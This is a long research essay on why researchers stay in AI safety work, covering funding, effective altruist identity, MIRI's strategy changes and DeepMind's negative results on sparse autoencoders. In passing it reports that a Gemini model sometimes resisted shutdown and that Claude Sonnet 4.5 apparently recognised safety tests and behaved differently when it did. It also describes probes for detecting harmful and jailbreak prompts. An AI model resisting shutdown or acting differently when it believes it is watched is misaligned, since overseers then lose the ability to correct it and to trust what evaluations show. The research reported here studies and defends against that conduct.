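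The objection is right if the institutional explanation means that a particular employer or funder keeps people in the field, since every researcher who continues elsewhere counts against that. But the explanation could mean only that people stay for as long as somebody in the field will pay them, which predicts moves such as those from OpenAI to Anthropic. To test this broader claim, a study would need people who had no paid safety job available, or who turned down a better-paid job outside the field.

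AI Safety Camp's organisers come closest to having no paid job. They worked through one edition without a salary, then refused to do so again. The broader claim predicts only the refusal. Their behaviour suggests that money limits how long people stay but is not their reason for staying. The amount needed can be small, since Ellen was willing to organise another edition for $30,500.

Rejected job offers would be useful evidence, but nobody appears to collect them systematically. Ough writes that FHI's administrators could have earned enormous corporate salaries but accepted Oxford's pay scale instead. Something other than pay attracted them, although what attracts people to a field may not keep them there when conditions become unpleasant. Tanya Singh sometimes worked 22-hour days for FHI when it was short of staff because of the freeze, and she left in June 2022.

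Some of the new employers also existed only because researchers had decided to stay in the field. Armstrong and Kokotajlo helped to found the organisations they moved to, and FHI's governance team turned itself into one. These jobs can't be the original reason the researchers stayed, although they still needed someone to fund their work. A study of retention should therefore record whether each person joined an existing organisation or started one, and how long they went without pay in between.

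If the broader claim is right, people should also leave the field more often when fewer employers want their skills. The cases support this a little. OpenAI's researchers could choose between several rich companies, and Leike was out of work for about two weeks. Arkose, Apart and the camp all trained or recruited other researchers, and such groups depend largely on Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for general funding. If all three turn a group down, its organisers may have to find another kind of work or live on savings.

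## Researchers who left effective altruism or rationalism and stayed in safety work

The funding losses and closures mostly took away researchers' pay or employers, but not their friends. A researcher who breaks with effective altruism or the rationalist community but keeps her salary is in the opposite position. If membership keeps people in the field, many who give it up should eventually leave safety work too. Some researchers have publicly stopped calling themselves effective altruists and stayed in safety work, but how strongly this counts against the identity-based explanation depends on what else they gave up.

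### Four ways to leave

The smallest step a researcher can take away from effective altruism (EA) is to stop calling herself an effective altruist and change nothing else. After FTX collapsed, 31% of surveyed members did roughly this, in that they stopped saying "EA" but went on promoting its ideas. A researcher can also stop going to conferences and reading the forums, reject the movement's ideas, or lose her friends in it.

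People often stay involved in a movement without fully identifying with it. One member of a local group has written that the label feels wrong because of core philosophical disagreements, but still takes part. Another writer, who works in AI safety, never felt comfortable in the movement but stayed involved because it was useful. That writer thought involvement was probably more useful in AI safety than in global health, which suggests the tie was more like a professional network than an identity.

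Rejecting the ideas and losing the friendships are the serious tests of whether a researcher will stay in safety work. A researcher who rejects the ideas no longer has the community's reasons for choosing the work, and one who loses the friendships no longer has the company that made it pleasant or respectable. Leaving the forums could matter a lot to someone who works alone in a small town but hardly at all to someone who shares an office with effective altruists.

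### What leavers have written about themselves

The 2025 essay *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* describes former effective altruists who now identify solely as "people working on AI safety". According to the essay, insiders see this shift as much bigger than a trend. The former effective altruists think the movement pointed them to the right problem and has served its purpose, and that its name and moral language now hinder hiring and political alliances.

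According to the essay, these researchers dropped the label for practical reasons but kept the belief that had brought them in. It gives no count of them. Its main scene is a retreat held by a local group that had switched to a neutral name. Only three or four of the roughly 25 people there were vegetarian or vegan, whereas the author would have expected about 70% at a retreat before 2023. The scene is partly fictional, and even an exact record wouldn't show whether old members had changed or new people had replaced them.

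A safety researcher who had stopped identifying as an effective altruist and now preferred "EA-adjacent" said the change had nothing to do with FTX or public relations. The researcher had come to reject moral realism (the view that there are objective moral facts), utilitarianism, longtermism and the demand to care equally about everyone. In the researcher's view, the case for preventing an AI catastrophe doesn't depend on any of these ideas.

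This is probably the best single piece of evidence against the identity-based explanation, because the researcher gave up the ideas as well as the name and kept working. Conviction explains the case well. But in the same reply, the researcher thanks effective altruist donors and organisations for supporting the research and hopes that everyone will go on cooperating, so the researcher still had the money and many of the colleagues. The essay also raises the possibility that the philosophical reasons came after the decision, to justify following a trend. The researcher answered that the change came after long reflection, which outsiders can't check.

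Dan Hendrycks, the sceptic about interpretability, is harder to classify because he doesn't say that he ever belonged to effective altruism, and he may never have. He has written that he has found the Bay Area's effective altruist community on AI risk intellectually dissatisfying since he began his doctorate at Berkeley. He called it the only game in town for a long time and hoped that AI safety would outgrow the movement.

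Holly Elmore did leave effective altruism, and not only in name. Elmore, who had worked at Rethink Priorities, wanted it to go back to being a movement that anyone could take part in. She says she was forced out when she took up PauseAI, a campaign to halt the development of advanced AI, and she now runs its US branch. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, she has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. But she left in order to start this work, so her case shows that someone can enter AI safety campaigning against the community's wishes, not what happens to a safety researcher who loses the community.

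Comparable accounts from former rationalists are scarcer. One reason may be that rationalism has no pledge and fewer organisations that use its name, so there is less to resign from. Leaving its forums also puts safety researchers at a professional disadvantage, because others in the field publish there. A researcher who has lost interest in the rationalist community may therefore keep posting on LessWrong, and so still look like a member.

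### Rebranding as policy

The shift away from effective altruism was partly organised, not only a matter of individual choice. Matt Reardon was an adviser in 2022 at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism and now concentrates on AI. In *Effective altruism will be great again* (2026), he describes a deliberate attempt to build a professional AI safety "field" in place of an effective altruist "community".

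Before FTX failed, the movement was already becoming more professional, and its members increasingly agreed that AI mattered more than anything else. It now needed people who were good at their jobs, even if they had no interest in pledges, veganism or unusual theories of decision-making. An accountant at an AI safety group, for example, did not need to learn moral philosophy. Reardon considers hiring such people a worthwhile experiment, and writes that after FTX it became "the only lifeboat in a storm".

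If he is right, we can infer little about a person from the fact that they no longer use the label. An employee doesn't choose to drop it when their organisation deletes "effective altruism" from its website, and someone who joins the following year never acquires it. Reardon has an interest in the matter, since he is starting a project to revive effective altruist groups. He also appears to have written *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, so the two essays are best treated as a single source.

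Some people who don't work on AI are leaving the movement too. One of them, commenting on Reardon's essay, wrote that their values hadn't changed but that the community offered them less, professionally and socially, than it had in 2022. The people they met at its conferences could rarely help with their work. If many such members leave, those who remain will be more concerned with AI on average. The movement and the safety field could then overlap more, even as safety researchers stop using the movement's name for themselves.

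Researchers now also have a political reason to drop the effective altruism label. La Opinión's *Detrás del temor a la IA en Silicon Valley hay una filosofía* (2026) reports that official US Defense Department accounts circulated the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". A researcher who hopes to advise the government might remove the term from her biography while keeping the same views and friends. Any count of departures from 2026 will include some people who dropped the label out of caution.

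### Anthropic's leaders

The most public distancing from effective altruism has come from Anthropic, which has some of the closest ties to the movement. In 2025 its president, Daniela Amodei, told Wired that she didn't identify with the terminology of effective altruism and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". In a later interview she was milder and compared herself to someone who agrees with parts of a political ideology but has no affiliation. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* reported in October 2026 that her brother Dario, the chief executive, also says he is not part of the movement.

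Anthropic's connections to effective altruism are easy to find. Dario Amodei signed the movement's best-known pledge, to give away 10% of one's income, in 2010, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026). Another co-founder, Ben Mann, published a post in 2019 explaining why he had come to identify as an effective altruist. In January 2025 the company hired Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei. Fortune (2025) reported that he would help with safety strategy.

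The ideas seem to have survived as well. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, recalls a car journey with Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students, during which they discussed how to find the charities that do the most good. The article values the 80% of their shares that Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away at $112 billion, at the November 2026 IPO price.

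It isn't clear that the Amodeis ever left effective altruism. By one account they never publicly embraced the label, and when Dario Amodei signed the pledge it was about poverty in developing countries, widening to other causes only in 2014. They were also speaking for a company that has to consider customers and regulators. Some effective altruists called Daniela Amodei's first statement evasive. One Anthropic employee, who still identifies as an effective altruist and knows many colleagues who do, thought the published quotations gave a misleading picture of the company. The Amodeis' statements are useful evidence of how a company handles an awkward label, but running a business worth more than a trillion dollars gives them many other reasons to stay in AI.

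Staff counts are a little more helpful. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruist conference in San Francisco in February 2026, according to Transformer, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Three of the Anthropic registrants were recruiters, who may have gone to find staff. Infobae cites a Wall Street Journal count of at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees who have signed the 10% pledge. Neither count separates safety researchers from other staff, and calculating a share would also require the total number of safety researchers at the company.

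### What the surveys leave out

No published survey appears to track whether people who left either community stayed in safety work. There also seems to be no good recent estimate of how many safety researchers identify with either one.

AE Studio's 2024 *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* is the closest evidence on this group. It covers about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists. About 55% of the alignment researchers called themselves politically progressive, compared with 80% of the effective altruists. The effective altruists also put more moral weight on compassion, and the researchers put more on liberty. In their written answers, alignment researchers described themselves as more technical and practical than typical effective altruists or rationalists.

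The design of the surveys helped to produce this contrast, which makes it weaker evidence that alignment researchers are a group with their own identity. The effective altruist survey was only for people not doing technical alignment work, so effective altruists who did such work belonged in the alignment sample. The alignment survey also included a question about how the typical alignment researcher differed from the typical effective altruist or rationalist, which encouraged respondents to think of differences.

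AE Studio recruited nearly all its survey respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so anyone who had stopped reading both would have missed the invitation. It offered to donate $40 for each response from an alignment researcher who currently had a grant, which gave people who had lost their funding less reason to answer. Only about 40% of the alignment sample, roughly 50 people, had been involved for two years or more. They would be the obvious people to trace now, but the published answers are anonymous.

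Effective altruism's own 2024 survey sampled the movement rather than the safety field, so it can't show what share of safety researchers belong to the movement. Of the roughly 1,850 people who answered its questions on causes, 35% called AI risk a top priority. More engaged respondents rated it higher, which fits both the identity explanation and the conviction explanation.

### Left or kept, identity and work

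The public accounts fall almost entirely on one side of a simple table:

| | Still in safety work | Left safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the identity | Neel Nanda, and the Anthropic employee who still identifies as an effective altruist | No clear public account |
| Gave up the identity | The researcher who rejected the movement's main ideas, and the former members described in the 2025 essay | No clear public account |

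Plenty of people kept the effective altruist label, including Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. In April 2025, he wrote in *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* that he was still an effective altruist, not "EA adjacent", and that FTX had no bearing on whether he endorsed the philosophy (Nanda, 2025).

*I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) recounts one person's four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher. The author had nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020, thanks to Paul Christiano, and calls funding the main requirement because it makes everything else possible. The author urges others to stay in alignment, and so apparently still believed in the work after losing the ability to do it, which fits the institutional explanation. But the account doesn't make clear whether the author identified with either community, so it can't go in the table.

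The right-hand column is probably empty because people who have left both the community and the field have little reason to write about leaving. Researchers who stay in AI safety have colleagues who care whether they still call themselves effective altruists or rationalists, and a forum where they can say so.

Without that column, even a long list of leavers who stayed would prove little. Suppose that 200 safety researchers were effective altruists in 2022, and that a diligent reader of the forums later finds 40 who gave up the identity and still do safety work. Here are two invented histories that would both produce those 40 people:

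| | Gave up the identity | Of these, still in safety work | Kept the identity | Of these, still in safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First history | 50 | 40 (80%) | 150 | 120 (80%) |
| Second history | 100 | 40 (40%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |

In the first case, giving up the identity doesn't affect retention. In the second, people who gave it up are 50 percentage points less likely to have stayed. A reader would find the same 40 accounts in both cases and might well conclude from them that identity doesn't matter.

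Even full counts wouldn't establish causes, since doubts about AI risk can lead someone to leave both the movement and the field. An excellent safety job could also hide the effect of identity, because researchers who have one can most easily risk upsetting their old friends. The order of events would help distinguish doubts from identity as the cause. If doubts about AI came first, they more likely caused both departures. Identity becomes more plausible if a researcher quarreled with friends first and lost interest in the work a year later.

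People who kept the identity but left safety work would also be informative. Effective altruists are supposed to work on whatever does the most good, which need not be AI. Reardon thinks that if the threat from AI disappeared, the best of them would turn to animal welfare the next day. So the identity keeps people in AI safety only while the movement ranks AI near the top of its priorities. If many committed effective altruists have already moved from safety to other causes, belonging to the movement wasn't enough to keep them in the field. If departures rose after the movement lowered its ranking of AI, that would be evidence that the identity had been keeping people there.

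### A new identity in place of the old one

Perhaps the researchers who left these movements moved from one community to another. A researcher who stops being an effective altruist and becomes one of the "people working on AI safety" may have the same friends, office and funder as before. She would then still belong to a community, so her staying in the field wouldn't be evidence against the idea that belonging keeps people there.

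AI safety has its own places to train, find funding and publish, all within what Transformer calls the field's "ideological island". Karnofsky has written that many Anthropic employees are socially integrated into the AI safety community and could become major donors to non-profits that might review the company's safety claims. Some researchers may soon be funded by their friends, whether or not they call themselves effective altruists or rationalists. The 2026 essay *What just happened?* describes alignment researchers as a community that thinks about its effect on the world more earnestly than any other of its size. It also argues that they no longer have a widely shared definition of alignment. If they still see themselves as a community, they must have something else in common, though that could be worry about AI as easily as friendship.

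A name change alone is weak evidence for replacement. When Open Philanthropy changed its name in November 2025, the reason it gave was to distinguish itself from its main donors' foundation, not to escape effective altruism.

The replacement and independence explanations predict different outcomes for people who break with the old community and never join the new one. For example, one researcher who falls out with effective altruist friends might move into an office full of safety researchers who go to the same parties, while another might take a post in a university department where nobody else works on AI risk. If people stay because a new identity has replaced the old one, those in the second position should leave the field more often. If they are independent of both communities, they should stay about as long as those in the first, provided that their pay and prospects are similar. A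 study would need to record friendships at the time of the break, because anyone who stays in the field for another three years will make friends there.

The timing of departures from safety work could also help distinguish the two accounts. On the replacement account, researchers should be most likely to leave after they have lost their old friends and before they have found new ones. The independence account predicts no such cluster, apart from any effect of the upheaval on their jobs.

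Nearly everyone who works in a field for long enough comes to identify with it, but that doesn't necessarily mean they stay because of the people. If calling oneself a safety researcher counted as belonging, no one could stay in the field without belonging, so no evidence could count against the identity-based explanation. The explanation can be tested only if belonging means having ties that a researcher could lose while keeping her job, such as close friends, a shared house or invitations to parties. The leavers who have written about themselves mostly discuss labels and philosophy, and none of them clearly describes losing all of these ties and staying in safety work.

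## What researchers did when their method failed

The people who dropped the effective altruist label mostly kept their tools and skills. Other safety researchers have kept their colleagues and pay, but a technique they had spent years on failed. If shared methods hold the field together, these researchers should scatter or leave, whereas if institutions or identity do, they should stay and take up something else.

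Unlike the cold fusion researchers, who never accepted that their experiments had failed, two AI safety groups have publicly conceded that their research fell short: MIRI in 2020 and Google DeepMind's interpretability team in 2025. Neither lost its funding as a result, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain any departures. But a failed experiment gives a chemist less reason to care about the subject, whereas safety researchers who can't find a way to control AI have more reason to fear it. Failure may therefore strengthen their conviction, which makes it harder to tell why they stay in the field.

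### Agent foundations and MIRI's changes of course

Agent foundations is the attempt to work out, mostly with mathematics, what it means to be a rational agent in the real world. Simple models separate the agent from its environment with a fixed boundary, like a player in front of a chessboard. But a real AI system is part of the world it reasons about. It runs on hardware it might alter, people may predict its choices by reading its code, and the world is too complicated for it to model completely.

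In 2020, for example, Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames dropped the fixed boundary between agent and environment and let it depend on how one divides up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism, introduced the same year by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, describes how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one can consider.

MIRI has changed its main activity at least five times. Bourgon (2024) writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that its founders wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. It focused on building communities, including the rationalist one, from about 2006, then moved to agent foundations in 2013 and to a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. In 2023 it put policy and communications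 first.

In 2020, MIRI announced that its 2017 programme had largely failed, though its work on agent foundations continued. The programme's researchers had looked for a new basis for AI that people could align, one that didn't rely on gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments that train today's neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory.

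Some of the programme's staff left MIRI, which was moving away from work they were particularly suited to. Others tried to rescue the research or began different experiments. The departures are roughly what the method-based explanation predicts, but MIRI didn't say who left or how many, and those who left may have found other safety jobs.

Better-known people are easier to trace. Soares and Yudkowsky stayed at MIRI, and both came to believe that humanity should make people smarter before it attempts technical alignment. Yudkowsky also called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. Buck Shlegeris went on to lead Redwood Research, a safety non-profit that MIRI had helped with office space, and Evan Hubinger moved to Anthropic. MIRI's agent foundations team left in 2024, planning to continue as independent researchers.

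Retention looks high, but of these people only Soares and Yudkowsky are on record as having lost faith in their own main project, and they were running it. MIRI didn't name the people who best fit the test. It kept most of its research confidential and warned that its published work was unrepresentative. Garrabrant and Kosoy can be traced because they published on agent foundations, which they had not given up.

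MIRI's staff also had other reasons to stay. MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020 and skipped its formal winter fundraiser. Because of the pandemic, many of its researchers spent that year living and working together in rural houses. They found that this sped up their research and led them to change direction more often, including away from the 2017 programme. Close community ties may therefore have made it easier to drop a method without leaving the group.

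The later turn to policy was a bigger break, because MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone's technical research would succeed in time. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) described an extinction-level catastrophe as extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research. It still supported some alignment work. Bourgon's update also gives a more hopeful reason for the change, that politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected.

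Few of a mathematician's skills help in persuading a senator. One reader of the update wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge could make the switch, and one staff member formally dissented, arguing that research was still MIRI's strength and that its experience with agent foundations could inform safety standards. We might expect that response from someone attached to a method. The leaders seem more attached to the problem, and Bourgon writes that MIRI should drop any old views or plans that prove mistaken.

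### How sparse autoencoders work

The DeepMind case is better documented. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations, with each number produced by one neuron. Interpretability researchers first hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, but many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image-recognition model fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

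The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as combinations of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simplified example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Each neuron, looked at alone, would seem to have two unrelated meanings.

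A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a second network that takes a list of activations, x, turns it into a much longer list of features, f, most of them zero, and then uses those features to rebuild the original list. In a common version:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, x̂ is the rebuilt list, and training sets the values of W, V, b and c so as to minimise:

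‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part of the formula is the error in the rebuilt list. The second adds a penalty for every active feature, and λ sets the size of that penalty. A higher λ makes the autoencoder use fewer features, so the copy is easier to read but less accurate. Researchers then label each feature, for example "God", based on the texts that activate it. The formula doesn't reward a feature for matching a concept that the model really uses, so an autoencoder can score well without explaining anything.

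### The negative results

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, eight researchers at Google DeepMind, reported on whether sparse autoencoders were useful in practice for detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. Researchers fit the weights using prompts already labelled harmful or harmless.

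The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some with unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording meant to make a model ignore its rules). The researchers expected a detector built on a few clear features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns. But the ordinary probe was nearly perfect on both sets. A detector using a single feature couldn't fit the training prompts. One using about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

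The autoencoders did help the team find flaws in its data, such as formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. An ordinary probe might have learned the wrong pattern from the uncorrected data, so correcting it made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler techniques could do this sort of checking too.

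In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe being repeatedly misled by promising results that vanished once they found a strong enough rival technique. They found this discouraging because "we really wanted SAEs to win". Two of their co-authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two results are not fully independent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) supports both results with an artificial test in which the researchers knew the true features. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations.

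### What the DeepMind team did next

Smith and colleagues gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and planned to study deception and models that reason at length. In late 2025 Nanda's team went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, giving up the goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. The team would choose problems that matter for safety and try the simplest technique first, even if it involved no interpretability. For instance, when they investigated why a Gemini model sometimes resisted being shut down, they read its written reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told the model that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

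Six of the eight people who reported the negative results also co-wrote a 2026 paper led by Engels, which came from a collaboration involving the same team. The other two, Lewis Smith and Tom Lieberum, may well have stayed too, since their absence from one paper doesn't mean they left.

The earlier invented example gave each researcher a 0.5 chance of staying under the method-based explanation and 0.8 under the others. On those figures, six out of eight staying is about 2.7 times as likely under the other explanations, and all eight staying is about 43 times as likely. But this assumes each researcher decided independently, and these researchers share an employer and changed strategy together. If they in effect made a single decision, the ratio is only 0.8 divided by 0.5, or 1.6.

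The team's stated reasons suggest that both conviction and skills shaped its choices. Its members write that their priority is for advanced AI to go well and that they don't much care whether anyone still calls them an interpretability team. They also write that interpretability researchers have "skills, tools, and tastes that transfer well to important problems", and they choose projects where those skills give them an advantage. Perhaps conviction kept them in safety research and their skills determined what they did there. Their jobs at Google may have mattered as much as either, though people rarely mention salary when explaining their research priorities.

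One commenter on the essay was unhappy that researchers had adapted, writing that "everyone sure seems to have given up" on a fundamental understanding of intelligence. The commenter suspected that habits of argument from effective altruism were partly responsible. If so, identity influences which methods people choose, as well as whether they stay. The complaint also suggests that a group can keep all its members while they agree less about what problem they are trying to solve.

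The team probably kept its method, but for a narrower set of uses. Smith and colleagues wrote that they were not committing to giving up on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of free tools that included new sparse autoencoders for every layer of its Gemma 3 models. Outside the company, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that the technique is good at discovering concepts researchers hadn't thought to look for, but worse at detecting ones they can already name. Nanda's team had reached much the same view.

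### The return to neurons

Sparse autoencoders had themselves replaced a method that seemed to have failed, the study of individual neurons. Nick Cammarata was one of the researchers using that method around 2020. In 2023, at OpenAI, he started a project that used automated tools to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. The project found only about 1.7% of them interpretable. According to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he has said he walked away from interpretability "pessimistic".

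He came back. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, written at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. The neuron for cats and cars, for example, responds to V-shapes. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a modern open model, about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job. (A neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles.)

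TheZvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. A fairer comparison would use the same, older model both times. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. That is still a large change, although it depends partly on how loosely one defines a single meaning. Nanda thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose and called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

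Later work supports much of the claim. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model's specialised sub-networks, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 models and found that bigger ones need more neurons for each piece of text, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

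Neurons are not yet better than the simple techniques that beat sparse autoencoders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, though they could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

Cammarata's career comes closest to what the method-based explanation predicts, since he gave up when the tools failed and was working on neurons again when they succeeded. But he is one person, and money may also have attracted him, because investors valued his new employer at $1.25 billion in February 2026. His colleagues mostly changed method without leaving. Goodfire had built an earlier project, *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, on a sparse autoencoder, and Curt Tigges had helped create a set of tests for sparse autoencoders.

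Researchers kept using automated descriptions each time they changed what they studied, as Galison's account of physics would lead one to expect, and the technique improved. Cammarata's 2023 project used the descriptions for neurons, the DeepMind team used them to judge the features of sparse autoencoders, and Tigges and colleagues went back to neurons, using AI agents to write the descriptions.

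### What should count as a method

That continuity is real, but it makes the method-based explanation too easy to defend. In the DeepMind case, "method" could mean training sparse autoencoders, which the team largely stopped doing, though its members stayed. It could also mean examining a model's activations, which they only partly gave up, or running careful experiments on language models, which they never gave up. Someone who chooses among these meanings after seeing the result can explain any outcome, by saying either that the researchers stayed because a skill survived or that they left because they lost the skill that mattered.

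To avoid this, a study has to fix its definition before it counts who stayed. The definition should also identify something that could hold people in AI safety in particular. One possibility is the following:

*A group's method is the technique behind most of its main results in the previous two years, provided that an experienced machine learning researcher would need at least six months to learn it and that it is much more useful inside AI safety than outside. The group has lost its method when its members state in writing that it has failed and stop using it as their main technique.*

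The exact periods are arbitrary, but there are reasons for the conditions. Losing a technique that anyone can learn in two weeks wouldn't drive people away, because it is too easy to replace. General skill with language models doesn't qualify, because it is just as useful outside safety research. Requiring a written statement excludes cases like cold fusion.

Agent foundations meets the first part of this definition, since it takes a long time to learn and has few uses elsewhere, but the researchers who specialised in it never declared it a failure. Sparse autoencoders are a borderline case. They had little use outside interpretability, but a good programmer could probably learn to train one within weeks, and the DeepMind team already knew several other ways to study a model. If so, the team lost little when the method failed, and the fact that its members stayed isn't strong evidence against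 the method-based explanation. MIRI's 2017 programme probably fits best, because its staff had spent three years on an unusual approach that its leaders then abandoned. A list of those staff and their later jobs would be better evidence than everything known about the DeepMind team.

A defender of Galison's view could object that this definition leaves out the chain of overlapping practices he had in mind. That version can also be tested if someone names in advance which practice will survive. In 2023, for example, a researcher could have named automated descriptions and predicted that people skilled in them would stay in interpretability longer than people whose expertise was in sparse autoencoders alone.

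### When language models gave researchers something to test

The field has also gained methods. Early safety researchers had to reason about machines that didn't exist, whereas their successors could experiment on language models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives a recent example. Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in certain safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Its researchers compared the model's activations on prompts about being tested with those on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference while the model was running. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda says nobody could have studied this properly a year earlier, because models weren't capable enough.

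Better models brought tools, money and conviction to research into the inner mechanisms of neural networks, so we can't tell from the field's growth alone which of them attracted people. Wiblin writes that the field grew in five years from a handful of people to hundreds. If tools attract people, newcomers should have arrived as the tools improved, which fits this timing, and some should have had no ties to effective altruism or rationalism. But Astral Codex Ten also describes tens of millions of dollars going into this work after the first successes with sparse autoencoders, and at MIRI the release of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made some researchers more worried that dangerous AI was close.

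The routes newcomers took are more informative. Before language models became the main object of study, MIRI typically found its recruits at its own workshops, which lasted four and a half days with all expenses paid. Joshua Engels came in later, working on sparse autoencoders under Nanda in MATS, the mentoring programme. He then published the negative results with Kantamneni, and by 2026 he was a lead author on the DeepMind team's paper. Sparse autoencoders gave him a subject and a way to show what he could do, but he found his mentor through a programme funded largely by donors close to effective altruism. Jasmine Shone did her work on neurons through a fellowship at Anthropic.

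Peng and colleagues show how the tools can spread to other uses without such a programme. They recommend sparse autoencoders for safety research, but also for studying fairness and for the social and health sciences. People who adopt the technique for these other purposes use one of the field's methods without necessarily joining the field, at least if AI safety means preventing catastrophes.

Knowing whether newcomers encountered the tools or the community first would help separate the influence of the two. Newcomers probably came through the tools if they spent months experimenting on a language model before hearing of LessWrong, but not if they read the forum for years and learned to program in order to be useful. Engels's papers show when he began publishing on sparse autoencoders, but not why he applied to MATS.

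## Safety researchers who never belonged to the community

People who leave effective altruism have already read its arguments, made friends in it and perhaps chosen a career on its advice, so if they stay in safety work, the community may still be part of the reason. People who never joined don't have this history. If they do much the same work as members and stay in it as long, then people don't need to belong to the community to stay in the field.

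The community could still have been necessary to start the field. A religious order may found a hospital that later employs mostly unbelievers, who stay for the salary or because they care about the patients. We can infer little about why the hospital exists from their reasons for staying. Similarly, an engineer who has never heard of LessWrong might spend ten years testing models on a team that forum members set up.

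Many safety researchers appear to be outsiders, including machine learning academics, company safety teams, Chinese researchers and the staff of government institutes. It is fairly easy to show that they work on some of the same problems as community members, but much harder to show that they have no ties to the community or how long they stay in the field.

### Who counts as an outsider

A researcher's employer or publication record is poor evidence of their ties to the community. A safety engineer at Microsoft may have read the forums for years, and a postdoc who publishes only in academic journals may share a house with effective altruists. Anyone studying outsiders would have to ask each person about events, forum use and friends, and whether they identify with either movement.

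Guessing who belongs to the community would make members and outsiders look more alike than they are. Suppose 90% of members and 60% of outsiders stay in the field. A researcher assumes 100 people at technology companies are outsiders, but 40 of them are members. Retention in this group would then be 72%, and the measured gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 18.

It is also more useful to ask safety researchers what ties they had to the community when they entered the field than what ties they have now. Someone who works in AI safety for five years will probably make friends in the community, while someone who leaves after six months has less chance to. A survey of current ties would therefore count many long-serving outsiders as members and make outsiders look less persistent than they are.

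Even if the answers are accurate, outsiders may differ from members in age, pay or job security. A tenured professor, for example, can drop AI safety for another subject and keep her salary, which an employee of a safety non-profit usually can't.

### Academics and the width of the field

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers. They searched two large databases, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and screened nearly 2,800 results. The most common of the eight categories of concern was noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when its input is corrupted. The few papers on existential risk fell into the least common category, undesirable behaviour.

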